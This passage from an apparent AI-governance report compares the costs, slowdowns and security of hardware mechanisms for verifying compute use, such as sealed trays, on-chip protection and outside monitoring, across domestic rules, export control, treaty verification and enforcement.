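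For a Vera Rubin GPU, 1–2% of the four-year cost is $1,250–2,500, 5% is $6,250 and 20% is $25,000. A one-gigawatt site has about 256,000 of these GPUs, so each percentage point costs its owner about $320 million over four years.

The total burden, which counts lost work as well as added cost, is a better measure than added cost alone, because the owner would have to buy more GPUs to make up for the lost work. The sealed tray in the example meets a 2% limit on added cost, but its total burden of 6.2% is above even the limit for regulation.

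The limits also make more sense as judgements about competition than about what owners can afford. Ibarra and colleagues report that Vera Rubin produces about five times as much output per dollar as the GB200 on one model, so even with a 15% burden it would produce more than four times as much. But a company that bears the burden alone falls behind rivals with the same chips. If computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, a 6.2% burden sets the company back by nearly four weeks, and a 15% burden by about two months. A law or treaty that puts the same burden on everyone removes most of this disadvantage, which is a good reason to accept a higher limit in that case.

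### Four complete designs

The parts described in earlier sections fit together into four main designs. In the table, M marks a measured value and E an estimate.

| Design | Cooling | Added cost | Speed | Time until ready | Adversary it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing security features, seals and cameras | No change | Under 1% (E) | About 3% loss when answering requests, training steps 11–13% longer (M) | From 2027 (E) | A company that hides its cheating (E) |
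| Sealed tray or rack with a modified NIC | Coolant pipes through the wall, no thermal tests (E) | About 2% (E) | Sealed tray: as above (M). Sealed rack: little loss (E) | 2–4 years (E) | A state that hides its cheating, if inspectors visit (E) |
| Protection built into the chip | 0.5–8 °C hotter with a sensing layer (E) | About 1% (E) | As above if it encrypts NVLink (M) | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips (E) | Possibly a state that cheats openly (E) |
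| Outside monitoring in a guarded building | No change | Up to about 4% (E) | 10–100 milliseconds' delay at the edge of the cluster (E) | Months, once the gateway exists (E) | A state that hides its cheating, while guards have access (E) |

The only measured entries are for encryption, and they come from servers with eight Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured the encryption's overhead but did not test whether it would stop an attacker. The entries for adversaries are the least certain, because nobody has published an attack on any of the four designs as a complete system. Ansari says it is still an open question how much passing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor would reduce performance.

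The 4% for outside monitoring is the sum of the upper estimates for the gateway and its storage, taps on the storage network and between GPUs, and equipment to block other routes out of the cluster. Tapping only a site's outer cables would cost much less.

The next table gives the total burden from the formula, assuming that encrypted links make training steps 12% longer and reduce output by 3% when models answer requests.

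| Design | Other assumptions | Answering requests | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing features, seals and cameras | 0.5% added cost | 3.6% | 12.6% |
| Sealed trays with modified NICs | 2% added cost, 1% downtime | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| Sealed rack that nobody opens | 2% added cost, 6% of GPUs out of use on average, NVLink not encrypted | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Protection built into the chip | 1% added cost | 4.1% | 13.1% |
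| Outside monitoring | 4% added cost, one memory wipe a month | 4.1% | 4.1% |

For training, the choice depends mainly on how much NVLink encryption slows the work. Sealing the whole rack avoids the need for encryption, but the owner gradually loses GPUs that technicians can't replace. Sealing individual trays requires encryption, and the two designs cost the same if it makes training steps about 5% longer. If the slowdown is smaller, sealed trays are cheaper. Measuring the slowdown on Vera Rubin could therefore reverse the ranking, and a buyer should wait for those measurements before choosing.

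Few owners use all their GPUs for one purpose. If 30% of the work were training and 70% were answering requests, the burden of sealed trays would be about 9%. An owner could reduce that burden further by sealing only the machines that a rule covers.

### A test for compromises

Every design gives up some protection to save money or time or to preserve speed. A compromise is acceptable if the design still deters or stops the adversary it is meant for and its total burden on the owner's real work stays within the agreed limit. The first condition takes priority because a cheap design that the expected adversary can defeat is a waste of money, even if its burden is far below the limit.

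The seal that reveals tampering only half the time requires 300 extra visits a year at a site with 10,000 GPUs. At $1,000 each, those visits cost $120 per GPU over four years, or 0.1%. If the better seal would make a Rubin GPU even 0.2% slower, the weaker seal is the better choice for an agreement about large training runs, unless the owner has learned to restore it perfectly. The weaker seal fails the first condition for protecting model weights, because a thief needs to open only one device.

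### Domestic rules

Petrie and Aarne think that software backed by confidential computing may be secure enough for domestic rules, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack the hardware. A regulator can therefore accept seals that a state could defeat, and doesn't need a tamper response.

Much of the evidence already exists. Ansari notes that cloud providers record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing, and that software has recognised AI training from such data with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to disguise the training. Collecting these records adds almost nothing to hardware costs.

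The slowdown in training is the loss to avoid, because existing features with encrypted links would impose a burden of 12.6% there, above the 5% limit for regulation. A regulator could require these features for answering requests, where the burden is 3.6%, and accept billing records, seals and cameras for training. The record of training would be less trustworthy, but a company would still have to falsify several kinds of evidence so that they agree. The regulator would also still need a full list of the company's machines.

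### Export control

A seller has to persuade foreign customers to buy the protected chip, so even a small slowdown is a disadvantage. A location check costs little, at 0.04% of the four-year total. Its limited accuracy is tolerable if the aim is to find large diversions. A poorly protected key would defeat the purpose of the check, so extra money is better spent on protecting the key inside the chip than on a sealed tray.

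O'Gara and colleagues point out that reliable checks could give chip makers more customers by reducing the pressure to extend export controls to more countries. If half the price of a $108,000 GPU is profit, a maker that spends $50 per GPU on checks recovers the money by selling one extra GPU for every 1,080.

### Treaty verification

Rival states can tolerate a higher cost if both pay it, and many would probably accept 5–10% for an agreement they wanted. They can also tolerate an extra tenth of a second when data leaves a cluster, but not a system that depends on one side's hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes confidential computing as fast but notes that users have to trust the hardware's vendor. China, for example, would have little reason to accept certificates that depend on keys controlled by an American company.

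Outside monitoring does best on this part of the test, and at about 4% it is also the cheapest of the designs for training. It is weakest against work that stays inside the cluster, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that taps on a chip's own connections would be very difficult to add. States could reduce this weakness by adding seals and regular memory wipes, then replace some of the guards with sealed trays or racks once inspectors from both sides have tested them.

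If the states needed an agreement soon, a delay of several years would be too long, so a less elegant system that works at existing sites is a better first choice than a guarantee processor that both sides might trust in the 2030s.

### Treaty enforcement

Enforcement reverses most of these priorities. States that want chips to keep complying with a rule after inspectors leave can reasonably accept a 20% burden and the loss of some chips to false alarms. At Rubin prices, the earlier rate of one false alarm per thousand devices a year would cost the owner of a 100,000-GPU fleet about $10.8 million annually, or 0.1% of the fleet's purchase price.

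A weak tamper response isn't acceptable as a way to save money, and seals, cameras and outside monitoring can't replace a strong one. The two remaining options are a tray with a much stronger tamper response than today's enclosures have, and protection built into the chip itself. Nobody has demonstrated either at the scale of an AI server.

Ansari describes a structural mismatch in which the mechanisms that treaties need most are also the least mature. For now, money spent on enforcement hardware pays for research. A treaty that relied on such hardware today would give its members false confidence. They would do better to agree on verification and plan their response to a breach.

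### Who pays

The people who choose the protection often don't bear its largest cost. A chip maker pays for the design and the silicon area, a cloud company pays for enclosures and inspections, and the developer who rents the GPUs loses computing time. If a maker saved $100 by fitting slower encryption circuits that reduced output by 3%, the user could lose nearly $4,000 over four years. A rule that requires protection should therefore also limit the measured slowdown.

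IFP argues that the early research needs public money because no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, and because the private sector tends to underinvest in public safety. Its proposed $30 million is tiny compared with the cost of deployment. It would come to $35 per GPU if spread over one year's Rubin GPUs.

Companies do have a reason to pay for some of the hardware themselves, because it could protect their model weights. Such protection is worth buying if

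value of the weights × reduction in the yearly chance of theft > yearly cost of protection

Suppose a model is worth $5 billion and tamper protection reduces the yearly chance of physical theft from 1% to 0.2%. The protection is worth $40 million a year. If the model runs on 100,000 GPUs, that is $1,600 per GPU over four years, or 1.3% of the cost of a Vera Rubin GPU. This would cover extra parts but not the loss from a 12% slowdown in training. If the company kept the weights on only 10,000 GPUs, it could justify spending ten times as much on each. Nobody knows the true chance of theft, so the result depends on the company's estimate.

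Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance to protect model weights, so they give it lower priority than tamper evidence in their own research programme. But buyers will pay mainly for protection against thieves. An owner who buys a sealed server to protect its weights has no commercial reason to pay for hardware that also stops the owner from breaking a rule, or whose design a rival's inspectors can examine.

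Some of these protections have commercial uses. Customers who rent GPUs want protection from the machines' owners, and IFP compares verification to the odometer, which helped honest sellers of used cars prove their cars' mileage. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA could use such controls to stop customers from training AI on cheaper gaming GPUs, which its terms forbid. These uses could pay for the keys, encryption and part of the enclosure, but governments would probably still have to fund the open design, the independent attacks on it and the inspectors.
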